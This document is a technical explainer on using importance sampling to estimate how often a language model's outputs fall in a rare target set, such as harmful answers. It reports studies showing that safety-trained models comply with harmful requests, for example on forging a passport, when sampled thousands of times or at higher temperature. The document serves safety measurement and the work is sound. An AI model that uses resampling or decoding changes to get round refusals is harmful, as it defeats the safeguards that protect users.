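# Estimating how often a language model's outputs fall in a target set with importance sampling

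## The probability to be estimated, and why plain sampling runs out of hits

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every text it could write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT draw their answers at random from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The quantity to estimate is the probability that an answer falls in a chosen set, such as the texts that mention a certain word early on or the texts that a safety reviewer would call harmful. The simplest method is to generate many answers and count those in the set, but when such answers are rare, the count can stay at zero for a very long time. Importance sampling draws texts from a different distribution, one that produces such answers more often, and weights each draw to correct for the change in distribution. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural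 Sequence Models*, used it to estimate when particular words or events would next occur in a sequence. By 2026, safety researchers were using it to measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given request.

Small probabilities matter when a model handles many messages. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that, at that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million can still occur thousands of times a day.

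### The probability as a sum

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole sequence x of K tokens is the product of these next-token probabilities:

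p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_K | x₁, …, x_K₋₁)

Every factor also depends on the prompt, which the formula omits for brevity. One token marks the end of a text, so the formula covers texts of different lengths. Sampling each token in turn from its factor gives an exact sample from p. The probability p(x) of an existing text is just as easy to compute, by running the model on the text and multiplying the factors.

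Now pick a target set Q, the set of outputs whose total probability is wanted. The target model is the model, with its prompt and settings, whose behaviour is in question. The wanted probability is

P = Σ p(x), summed over every x in Q.

Boyd and colleagues showed that many natural questions take this form. "Which token comes ten steps from now?", "When does this word next appear?" and "Does A come before B?" each define a set of sequences, and the answer is the total probability of that set.

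The sum has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^K sequences of length K. Even if the tenth token is fixed, the first nine can vary in V⁹ ways, which for GPT-2 is about 2 × 10⁴². Older sequence models such as Markov chains avoid this problem. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, so all histories that end in the same symbol can share one calculation, and the sum takes only about K·V² steps. In a neural language model, the next-token probabilities depend on the whole history, so calculations can't be shared between different histories. The general problem is NP-hard, and no one knows an efficient method that covers every case.

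Sets defined by meaning, such as the harmful answers to a request, are harder still because no rule lists their members in advance. A classifier, called the judge and often itself a language model, has to label each finished answer as inside or outside the set, and its labels can be wrong.

### What exactly is random

P depends on both the model and its decoding settings, which control how the next token is chosen from the computed probabilities. The definition of the target model therefore includes these settings. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) separates two operations that most accounts treat as one. The software first transforms the next-token distribution, then samples from the result.

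Temperature is the most familiar transformation. A temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01 at some step. The unlikely token's probability rises to about 0.09 at temperature 2 and falls to about 0.0001 at temperature 0.5. If an event needs three such unlikely tokens in a row, its probability is one in a million at temperature 1, nearly 8 in 10,000 at temperature 2, and about one in a trillion at temperature 0.5.

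Truncation changes the distribution more drastically, by discarding tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95. Any text that needs a discarded token then has a probability of exactly zero. An event can therefore be rare under pure sampling, which leaves the distribution unchanged, and impossible under top-p, so a probability estimated under one does not apply to the other. According to Aboulalaâ, top-p is the default in deployed chatbots, while pure sampling is the right choice for studying the fitted model itself.

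There is some evidence that the settings affect safety behaviour in particular. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that internal features associated with refusing a request were active less often in the first few tokens at temperature 2 than at temperature 1, while control features of similar frequency did not change.

Greedy decoding, at the other extreme, always takes the most probable token. All the probability then rests on a single text, so for a fixed prompt P is either 0 or 1. On real hardware, the output can vary slightly between runs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) ran the same greedy test twice, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped because the grouping of prompts into batches changed the order of floating-point additions.

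The prompt can also be random, which gives a second estimation problem that is easy to confuse with the first. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, hold the prompt fixed and let the output vary. Their "query-risk" is the probability that an answer to that prompt counts as harmful. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead draw the prompt at random from a specified distribution and estimate how often the model's most probable next token is a particular token.

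The same overall rate can mean different things in the two settings. Suppose 1% of all answers are harmful. It may be that one prompt in a hundred always produces harm and the rest never do, or that every prompt produces harm 1% of the time. Sending the same prompt a hundred times is no more useful than sending it once in the first case, but has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in the second. Similarly, across billions of messages a day, a one-in-a-million rate produces thousands of cases a day only if it is the average over all the messages, and a rate measured on one unusual request is weak evidence about that average.

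### Counting hits

Plain Monte Carlo draws n outputs from the target model and reports the fraction that fall in the target set. Score each draw 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The average score is P, so the estimate is unbiased: over many repetitions it averages out to the right answer. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of the squared score is also P, and the variance of one draw is P − P² = P(1 − P). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, a general rule that Boyd (2024) sets out in *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models*. The estimate therefore has variance

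P(1 − P)/n.

This looks reassuring, since it shrinks as P shrinks. But an error of 0.001 is trivial when P is 0.3 and ruinous when P is 0.0001. What matters for rare events is the relative error, here the standard error (the square root of the variance) divided by P:

√((1 − P)/(nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP) for small P.

The expected number of hits in n samples is nP. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of hits, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 hits, no matter how many samples are needed to get them.

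| True probability P | Samples for 10% relative error | Expected hits in 10,000 samples | Chance of no hit in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 10,000 | 100 | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | about 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | about 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 0.00001 | about 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.000001 | about 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A 95% confidence interval that extends only 10% either side of the estimate needs nearly four times as many samples as a 10% relative error does, or about 3.8 million when P is 0.0001. Liu and colleagues estimate that P near 0.00001 requires around a million samples, which would give about ten hits and a relative error of roughly 32%.

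The plain sampling estimate is unbiased, so its average over all runs is correct, but no single run is useful when P is too small for the number of samples drawn. For example, if P is one in a million and each run draws 1,000 samples, the estimate is zero in 99.9% of runs. In nearly all the other runs, one sample hits the target set and the estimate is 0.001, which is a thousand times too high.

A run without hits still gives an upper bound on the true probability P. The chance of n misses in a row is (1 − P)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives P ≈ 3/n for large n. After n trials with no event, 3/n is therefore an upper 95% confidence bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes this "rule of three" as a very accurate approximation for large n. So 10,000 clean answers show only that P is probably below 0.0003. The true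 rate could still be 300 harmful answers per million, or far lower. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean samples. Wu and Hilton note that once P is far below 1/n, the sample average is almost always zero and cannot be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

Researchers have fallen back on plain sampling to check more sophisticated methods, but it too becomes imprecise when probabilities are very low. Wu and Hilton ran small transformers on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to get reference values for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At the lower end, they would expect only about four hits, which gives the reference value a relative error near 50%. The number of samples needed to see even one occurrence of an event with probability P scales as 1/P, and *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes that for rare events this number typically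 grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

### Harmful answers under repeated sampling

Estimating small probabilities matters mainly if well-trained models comply with some harmful requests, but too rarely to notice. Angell and colleagues tested whether this happens. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. One asks how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. Without using a jailbreak (wording designed to get round the model's safety training), they put each request to each of five safety-trained models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

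| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy test flagged five of 313 requests, while repeated sampling flagged about 230. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but somewhere past 1,000 samples it gave them to more. A safety ranking based on one answer per request can therefore be the reverse of a ranking that accounts for rare outputs.

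The right-hand column counts requests with at least one hit and does not directly measure P for each. In 10,000 tries, a request with P = 0.0001 has a 63% chance of at least one hit and a request with P = 0.5 is almost certain to have one, yet each counts only once if it does. A request with P = 0.00001 has less than a 10% chance of a hit, so the column misses most requests with P that low or lower. The two columns differ in decoding rule as well as number of draws, but the change of rule cannot explain why the count kept rising with more samples at a fixed temperature. The judge's accuracy also matters a great deal with this many draws, since one false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers would by itself flag 63% of the requests.

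Still, the models differ too much under the same judge for a common false-alarm rate to explain the whole pattern. It seems safe to conclude that many requests have small, non-zero rates of harmful answers. Finding these requests by plain sampling took 3.13 million answers per model, and estimating each rate with 10% relative error would take far more.

### Concentrated probability hurts twice

A language model usually puts nearly all of its probability on a tiny fraction of the V^K possible sequences. For example, in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen2.5 gave to a set of harmful prompts opened with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". When probability is concentrated like this and most of it lies outside the target set, plain Monte Carlo keeps drawing the same few kinds of answer and almost never lands in the set.

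An apparent remedy is to draw from the target set directly instead of from the model. This is simple for some sets. If Q is the set of sequences with a given word in tenth place, one can fill the first nine places with random tokens and put the word in the tenth, so that every draw is a hit. P equals |Q|, the number of sequences in the set, times the average of p(x) over the set. One can therefore estimate P by averaging p(x) over uniform draws from Q and multiplying by |Q|. This estimate is also unbiased.

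Uniform sampling fails because probability is also concentrated inside the set. Nine tokens picked at random are nearly always gibberish, which the model gives almost no probability, so the sample misses the few fluent sequences that make up almost all of P. Boyd and colleagues rejected uniform sampling because its variance is enormous when Q is large and the model puts most of its probability on a small part of Q.

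If a set contains one million sequences, and one of them carries 99% of P while the others share the remaining 1% equally, a thousand uniform draws from the set will miss that one sequence with probability 99.9%. The estimate is then about P/100. All thousand draws also return the same value, so the computed standard error is zero, which makes the wrong estimate look precise. In the rare run that includes the important sequence once, the estimate jumps to about 990P. Plain Monte Carlo's failure is easier to notice because it returns no hits, whereas uniform sampling can return a thousand hits and still give an estimate that is far too low.

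A good sampling scheme would have to draw outputs from the target set Q and draw more often those to which the model gives higher probability. Sampling from the model's distribution restricted to Q would do both, but it requires dividing every p(x) by P, the unknown probability we want to estimate. Importance sampling instead draws from a distribution that approximates the restricted one and uses weights to correct for the difference.

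## Importance sampling: the weighted estimate, its variance and its characteristic failure

According to Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, the use of importance sampling for small probabilities began with Kahn's work on nuclear shielding in 1950. A good shield stops nearly every particle, so almost none get through in a simulation that uses their natural rates. In 1953 Kahn and Marshall published the formula for the best distribution to sample from. The method also works for text because a language model can compute the exact probability of any text it is given.

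### The weighted estimate

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x under the target model, as before, and let g(x) be its probability under the proposal, the distribution we sample from. The proposal can be almost any distribution that lets us draw a text and compute its probability, such as a second language model or the same model with a different prompt.

Draw n texts from g and give each one the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/g(x). The estimate is the sum of the weights of the texts that fall in the target set Q, divided by n:

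P̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · 1_Q(xᵢ)

Here 1_Q(x) is 1 if x is in Q and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability 0.002 under the target model and 0.1 under the proposal, it is sampled fifty times as often as it would be from the target model, so each appearance gets a weight of 1/50.

The average of one term over draws from g is

Σ g(x) · [p(x)/g(x)] · 1_Q(x) = Σ p(x) over x in Q = P,

so the estimate is unbiased. The cancellation works only where g(x) is above zero. The proposal must therefore be able to produce every text in Q that the target model can produce. If it can't, the estimate settles on P minus the probability of the unreachable texts, and more samples don't help. Angell and colleagues impose a stricter condition, that the proposal must cover everything the target model can write, harmless answers included. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls this stricter rule a "safe harbour",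 since it makes the same proposal valid for any target set.

Decoding settings can break the condition without any visible sign. When both models use pure sampling, each can produce any output the other can. But if the target model uses pure sampling and the proposal uses top-p, the estimate misses every harmful answer containing a token that the proposal discards.

### The ideal proposal and the variance

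The estimate would have no variance at all if every draw landed in Q and carried the same weight. Both things happen when g is proportional to p inside Q and zero outside. Rescaled to sum to one, this is the ideal proposal

p*(x) = p(x)/P for x in Q, and 0 elsewhere.

Every weight then equals P, and a single draw gives the exact answer. Since P is unknown, the formula is only a benchmark for practical proposals.

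The variance of one draw is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

Σ p(x)²/g(x) over x in Q, minus P² = P² · [Σ p*(x)²/g(x) − 1].

The bracket is the chi-square divergence of p* from g, written χ²(p*‖g). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as g neglects texts that p* favours. Averaging n independent draws gives

Var(P̂) = P² · χ²(p*‖g) / n,

and the relative error is √(χ²/n). A relative error of 10% therefore takes 100·χ² samples. P has dropped out of the formula. An event with a probability of one in a billion costs no more than one with a probability of 1%, provided the proposal matches its ideal equally well.

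Plain Monte Carlo is the case g = p. Then Σ p*²/p = 1/P, so χ² = 1/P − 1 and the variance is P²(1/P − 1)/n = P(1 − P)/n, the formula from the previous section.

It helps to split the mismatch in two. Let h be the proposal's hit rate, the share of its draws that land in Q, and let g_Q be the distribution of those hits. Then

1 + χ²(p*‖g) = (1/h) · [1 + χ²(p*‖g_Q)].

The estimate's variance increases when the proposal misses the target set more often, and when it samples the set's members in proportions that differ from the model's. The first effect is easy to measure because h is the fraction of samples that fall in the set. The second is harder to measure because it depends on texts that may never have appeared in the sample.

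Suppose the target set Q has probability P = 0.0001 under the model, and the proposal lands in Q half the time, drawing outputs within Q in exact proportion to their probability under the model. Then 1 + χ² = 2, and 100 samples give a relative error of 10%. Plain Monte Carlo needs about a million samples for the same relative error.

### A proposal that misses most of the event

Suppose now that the event has two parts, because a model can comply with a dangerous request in two ways. Usually it gives a warning and then the instructions, but occasionally it complies bluntly, with no warning. Angell and colleagues print an answer of the first kind from Llama-3.1-8B, which notes that forging a passport is illegal and then sets out the steps "for educational purposes". Say that answers with a warning account for 90% of P and blunt answers for 10%. Someone builds a proposal by making the model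 more compliant, and nearly all of the proposal's compliant answers are blunt. It puts probability 0.49 on blunt answers and 0.01 on answers with a warning, and within each part the relative probabilities of the answers match the original model's.

The hit rate is still one half. But now

1 + χ² = 0.9²/0.01 + 0.1²/0.49 ≈ 81,

and a 10% relative error takes about 8,000 samples instead of 100. That is still far better than a million. The trouble comes if nobody knows about the imbalance and the budget is 50 samples, which would have been adequate for the well-proportioned proposal (14% relative error).

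A blunt answer has a weight of 0.1P/0.49, or about 0.00002. An answer with a warning has a weight of 0.9P/0.01, or 0.009, which is 441 times as large. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how many answers with a warning are in the sample.

| Answers with a warning among 50 draws | Share of runs | Typical estimate (true P = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 0.00019 |
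| 2 | 7.6% | 0.00037 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 0.00055 or more |

No row gives an estimate close to the correct value of 0.0001, although the average over all runs equals it. Most estimates are ten times too low, and a minority are too high. Estimates are skewed in this way whenever a proposal under-samples an important part of the event. The under-sampled texts have large weights because the proposal rarely produces them, so most runs contain none of them and give an estimate that is too low.

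The usual checks make the estimate look more reliable than it is. In a typical run from the top row, 25 of the 50 draws are hits, all with the same weight. The standard error computed from these draws is about 14% of the estimate, so the researcher would report 0.000010 ± 0.0000014 and be wrong by more than sixty of these computed standard errors. The true standard error at this sample size is 0.00013, almost ninety times the computed one.

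Effective sample size, the most common diagnostic for importance weights, gives an equally clean bill of health. It is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals the number of draws when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Applied to the 25 equal-weight hits, it gives 25, a perfect score. In a run that includes one answer with a warning, the effective sample size of the hits falls to about 1.1 and the estimate becomes 0.00019 ± 0.00018. That run looks terrible and is much nearer the truth. A researcher who discards it as spoiled by an outlier, or trims the large weight, throws away the only evidence of the main part of the event.

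A low effective sample size is still a useful warning. In an example from Owen, a project has ten tasks of random length, and the goal is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days. This happened in 2 of 10,000 ordinary simulations. Owen's first proposal made every task four times as long on average, and 10,000 draws gave an effective sample size of 4.9, with one draw holding 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path worked much better. With 200,000 draws, he estimated the probability at 0.000032, with a standard error of about 1% of that and about 1,200 times less variance than ordinary simulation. The effective sample size revealed the problem with the first proposal because the uneven weights appeared in the sample, but it cannot reveal that the draws have missed part of the event, because that part contributes no weights.

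Owen also shows that a proposal can miss part of the event without any human misjudgement. In his example, the event is that at least one of two independent normal variables exceeds 6, so it has two equally likely parts. The cross-entropy method, which tunes a proposal using its own earlier samples, shifts the proposal towards one part, and the estimate is about half the true value.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, consider the rule of sampling until the estimated variance drops below a tolerance. They show that the rule will very probably have stopped sampling by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. This size is the same for an easy problem and for one that needs astronomically many samples. Their bound on it is enormous (about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the objection to the rule is theoretical. They suggest instead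 monitoring the average share of the total weight held by the largest single weight. Their counterexample to this check has the same structure as the two-part event. The proposal spreads its draws evenly over N points, while the target puts half its probability on one of them, and all the weights are equal until that point is drawn.

### How many samples are enough

Variance can also mislead in the other direction, by demanding far more samples than a good estimate needs. A few extremely rare texts with enormous weights can inflate it even though they contribute little to P. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio:

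D = Σ p*(x) · log[p*(x)/g(x)].

They prove that about e^D samples are necessary and sufficient for P̂/P to be close to 1. With many times e^D samples, the relative error is small on average, and with many times fewer, the estimate is very likely too low. "Many times" here means that the logarithm of the sample size differs from D by more than the typical spread of log[p*(x)/g(x)] among texts drawn from p*.

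For plain Monte Carlo, every such ratio equals 1/P, so e^D is 10,000 when P = 0.0001. It is 2 for the well-proportioned proposal and about 49 for the lopsided one. A run of 50 samples from the lopsided proposal is therefore right at the threshold, which is consistent with its 60% chance of missing the main part.

*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^D never exceeds 1 + χ², but can be smaller by any amount. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with an example in which the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin, the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the quantity to estimate is the target's total probability, which is known to be 1. Their formulas give an e^D of about 3,700 and a 1 + χ² of about 2.8 million. When they simulated this case with up to a million draws, the computed standard deviation stayed fairly small even at sample sizes where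 the real error was large.

The theorem gives the scale of the problem but is no use for choosing a sample size, because D depends on the unknown p* and the constants are very loose. Owen calculated that a 95% guarantee from the version of the theorem for normalised weights would take more than 6.55 × 10¹² times e^D samples.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, November 2026) gives a sharper condition for sequences of problems in which the event may become ever rarer or the space ever larger. It proves that P̂/P converges to 1 exactly when p*(y)/g(y), divided by n, tends to zero for a text y drawn from the ideal proposal. This means the number of draws must be much larger than the factor by which the proposal under-samples a typical member of the event, as the target model would produce it. In the two-part example, this factor is 90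 for nine members out of ten. For plain Monte Carlo it is 1/P for every member, which recovers the rule that the expected number of hits must be large.

The hit rate is always at least e^(−D), so a proposal that seldom lands in the set must have a large divergence, but a proposal with a large divergence can still land there often. Beh and colleagues construct cases in which the expected number of hits grows without limit and the estimate still doesn't converge, so many hits don't guarantee an accurate estimate.

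One of their results complicates the choice of proposal. When the event is that a normal variable exceeds a high threshold, the normal distribution closest to p* in KL divergence has a bounded D however rare the event becomes, while plain Monte Carlo needs many times 1/P samples. But once the threshold is high enough, the weights from this proposal have infinite variance. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster when there are enough samples for both methods to work. For texts of limited length, the variance is always finite if the support condition holds, because the sum has finitely many terms, but it can still be so large that the distinction between finite and infinite variance hardly matters.

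### Normalised weights and defensive mixtures

Some distributions are known only up to a constant factor. One might be able to compute p(x)² for every text but not the sum of p(x)² over all texts, which is needed to turn the squares into probabilities. Self-normalised importance sampling gets round this by dividing by the total weight instead of by n:

P̃ = Σ wᵢ · 1_Q(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Normalising the weights by their sum cancels any unknown constant, but it introduces a small bias and requires sampling well outside Q too, because the draws outside Q supply nearly all of the denominator. Owen shows that the best proposal for this estimate puts half its draws in Q and half outside, and that the estimate's variance can't approach zero for a fixed number of samples. From his bound, the relative error for a rare event is at least about 2/√n, so a 10% error takes at least 400 samples with any proposal.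 Ordinary weights have no such lower limit, so there is little reason to normalise when a language model supplies both p(x) and g(x) in full.

A bad proposal can be worse than plain sampling, and a defensive mixture limits the damage. Hesterberg's idea is to include the target model in the proposal:

g_α(x) = α·p(x) + (1 − α)·g(x).

For texts, this means that each whole answer is sampled from the target model with probability α and from g otherwise. The weight is p(x)/g_α(x) whichever model produced the text, so both models have to score every answer. Since g_α(x) is at least α·p(x), no weight can exceed 1/α, and the variance is at most (P/α − P²)/n. With α = 0.1, the variance is at worst roughly that of plain Monte Carlo with a tenth of the samples.

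Hesterberg tested both ideas by estimating the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, which is exactly 1%. The proposal was a normal distribution centred on that threshold. He ran each experiment 2,000 times, with 40 draws per run. The errors below are the square roots of his mean squared errors, in percentage points.

| Proposal | Ordinary weights | Self-normalised weights |
|---|---|---|
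| Target distribution (plain Monte Carlo) | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Shifted distribution only | 0.26 | 2.03 |
| 90% shifted, 10% target | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 50% shifted, 50% target | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The shifted proposal with self-normalised weights did worse than no importance sampling. Mixing in 10% of the target distribution removed most of this disadvantage and made the estimate with ordinary weights almost no worse. Hesterberg generally sets α, the target distribution's share of the mixture, between 0.1 and 0.5, and recommends ordinary weights for estimating small probabilities.

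Bounding the weights gives limited protection when the event is very rare. Adding 10% of the target model to the lopsided proposal raises the number of samples needed from about 8,000 to about 8,900. The target model produces an answer with a warning only 9 times in 100,000, so the defensive part of the mixture almost never supplies one, and it takes draws away from the part that sometimes does. The largest weight in that example was already only 0.009, far below the cap of 10. The mixture helps when a proposal is badly wrong. If g had given those answers a probability of one in a billion, a 10% relative error would have required 81 billion samples without the mixture and about 9 million with it, which is still nine times as many as plain Monte Carlo needs.

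A mixture can find a neglected part of the event only if one of its components samples there. Owen's lecture describes mixtures with one component for each known way that a bridge or an electrical grid can fail. Owen and Zhou (2000) add a correction, called a control variate, based on the fact that each component's probabilities sum to one. The variance is then no higher than it would be using only the draws from the best component, and the researcher doesn't need to know which component that is. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, observe that giving every component an equal share of the draws minimises the worst-case regret but is wasteful when there are many components, so they optimise the shares instead. None of these methods protects against a failure mode that the researcher did not think to include.

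The cap of 1/α also depends on mixing the two models' distributions over whole texts. Angell and colleagues instead mix their next-token probabilities at every step, so each token's ratio is at most 1/α, but the product over T tokens can reach 1/α^T.

### Weights over long texts

The importance weight of a text is a product of one ratio per token:

w(x) = Π p(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁) / g(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁).

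Small differences between the two models compound over the length of an output. Suppose the logarithms of the per-token probability ratios are independent and roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the models typically differ by about 10% in the probability of each token written. The logarithm of the weight for a T-token output then has variance 0.01·T. Because the weights are roughly log-normal and must average 1 under g, their mean square is about e^(0.01·T). The effective sample size is therefore about e^(−0.01·T) times the number of draws.

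| Length in tokens | Effective fraction of the sample | Draws per effective draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 300 | 5% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 22,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.0000002% | 490 million |

At 1,000 tokens the mean weight is 1, but the median is 0.007. The heaviest draws, about one in 1,300, together carry half of the total weight. A sample of a few hundred answers will probably contain none of these draws and so give an estimate that is too low. This is the same reason the estimate is too low in the two-part example, although here no distinct part is responsible.

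A low effective fraction can cancel the advantage of a high hit rate. If half the draws land in the target set, and the weights of the hits vary as in the table, a 10% relative error takes about 440 samples for answers of 100 tokens and about 4.4 million for answers of 1,000. Plain Monte Carlo needs a million for the same error when P is 0.0001. The calculation is sensitive to how closely the models agree. Halving the standard deviation per token to 0.05 raises the effective fraction at 1,000 tokens from 0.005% to 8%. Real log-ratios are not independent, and if they tend to deviate in the same direction throughout an answer, the variance grows faster than in the table.

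The same arithmetic applies in reinforcement learning when one copy of a language model writes answers and another learns from them. If the writer lags behind the learner, importance weights have to correct for the difference. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with the writer ten updates behind. Even with the weights capped at 8, the effective sample size declined and then collapsed, after which the two copies diverged sharply and accuracy fell. Capping is common in training, where some bias is tolerable, but in measurement it lowers the estimate by reducing the weight of the texts that matter most. Huang and colleagues instead shrink the learning step when the effective sample size drops. They also point out that, even with no lag, the software that generates text and the software that trains on it can assign slightly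 different probabilities to the same tokens. Someone measuring a rare event would have the same problem if one program wrote the answers and another computed their weights.

Choosing each token well does not by itself stop the weights from spreading apart. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) aim to sample from a sharpened distribution, in which a text's probability is proportional to p(x) raised to a power above 1. They prove that, for proposals that choose each token using only the text so far, a particular sampling temperature removes all the variance due to the choice of the next token. The weights still spread apart because each step multiplies them by a factor that depends on how concentrated the model's next-token distribution is, and this differs between answers. The researchers therefore copy high-weight answers and drop low-weight ones part-way through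 generation, a form of sequential Monte Carlo. For a fixed target, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes the choice as either drawing more samples or reducing the divergence by approaching the target through intermediate distributions.

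## 2022: restricting each next-token choice to the target set

Boyd and colleagues gave the first general method for estimating such probabilities in neural sequence models. They wanted to forecast, for example, whether a student will hand in an assignment before leaving the page, or how many words remain in a sentence. For questions like these, one can list in advance the tokens allowed at each position. Restricting the target model's next-token choices to those tokens gives a proposal that needs no training, and every sample from it falls in the target set.

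### Questions as lists of allowed tokens

The simplest target sets are product sets, in which each position has its own list of allowed tokens and every sequence that takes one token from each list is a member. Boyd and colleagues split each question into product sets that don't overlap, so that the sets' probabilities add up to the answer.

| Question | Allowed tokens | Number of product sets |
|---|---|---|
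| Is token a in position K? | Anything in the first K − 1 positions, then a | 1 |
| Does a first appear in position K? | Anything except a in the first K − 1 positions, then a | 1 |
| Does a appear before b? | Neither a nor b in the first i − 1 positions, then a | One for each i = 1, 2, 3, … |
| Does a appear exactly n times in K positions? | a in n chosen positions, anything else in the others | The number of ways to choose n positions from K |

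A or B can also be a group of tokens, such as all the punctuation marks that end a sentence. The event that a token appears exactly three times in ten positions needs 120 product sets. "A before B" needs infinitely many, so in practice the sum stops at some position K and gives a lower bound. The same sum for "B before A" gives a second lower bound. The two true probabilities sum to at most one, so neither bound can be off by more than one minus the sum of the two bounds. With K = 30, that difference was below 10% in most of the data that Boyd and colleagues tried.

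### Mask, renormalise, sample

The ideal proposal restricts the model's distribution over whole texts to the target set, which requires knowing P. Boyd and colleagues restrict each next-token distribution instead. At position k, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the text so far to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Set the probabilities of the forbidden tokens to zero.
3. Add up the probabilities that remain. Call this sum the allowed mass, m_k.
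4. Divide the remaining probabilities by m_k so that they sum to one, and draw the next token from them.

An allowed token therefore has probability p/m_k under the proposal, where p is its probability under the model. The ratio of the two is m_k whichever allowed token comes up, and the importance weight of the whole text is

w(x) = m₁ · m₂ · … · m_K.

Suppose the target set is all texts in which a given word first appears in third place, and along one sampled text the model gives that word probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 in the three positions. The allowed masses are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, so the weight is their product, about 0.093. The estimate of P is the average weight over many such texts. Each sample takes K runs of the model, the same as an ordinary sample of that length, because every run already returns the probabilities needed to compute the allowed mass.

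A single batch of long samples can also be used to estimate the probability for every shorter horizon. For example, the first two tokens of the text above can be used to estimate the probability that the word first appears in second place, with a weight of 0.98 · 0.05 = 0.049. The estimates for different horizons then have correlated errors, but each is still unbiased.

When the target set depends only on whether token a is in position K, the first K − 1 tokens are unrestricted, so they are ordinary samples from the model. The weight is the probability that the model gives to a in position K. The entire gain over ordinary sampling comes from averaging that probability instead of drawing the last token and recording whether it is a.

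### Why the weights can't do worse than counting

Every allowed mass is a probability, so no weight can exceed 1. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average of w² is at most the average of w, which is P. The variance of one draw is therefore

(average of w²) − P² ≤ P − P² = P(1 − P),

which is the variance of one draw from the target model. For any single product set, this proposal can never do worse per sample than plain Monte Carlo. The bound also settles the question of coverage. The proposal gives each member of the target set at least as much probability as the model does, so no member is out of reach.

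The gain depends on how much the weights vary. Suppose the proposal is equally likely to take either of two paths, one with weight 0.002 and the other with weight 0.018. Then P is 0.01 and the variance per sample is 0.008², or 0.000064. Plain Monte Carlo has a variance per sample of 0.0099, about 155 times as much. Reaching a 10% relative error takes 64 samples instead of 9,900.

Now suppose that one opening word, which the model chooses 1% of the time, makes the event certain, while after any other opening word the event has probability 0.0001. P is again about 0.01. Every opening word is allowed, so the proposal picks the decisive one only 1% of the time, as the model does. Samples that start with it have weight 1, and all others have weight 0.0001. The variance is 0.00990, compared with 0.01000 for plain Monte Carlo, a reduction by a factor of about 1.01.

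Every draw lands in the target set in both examples, so the hit rate can't explain the difference. The mask removes tokens that are forbidden at the current step, but it doesn't change the relative odds of the allowed tokens, even when one of them makes the event ten thousand times more likely later. The ideal proposal would sample the decisive opening about 99% of the time.

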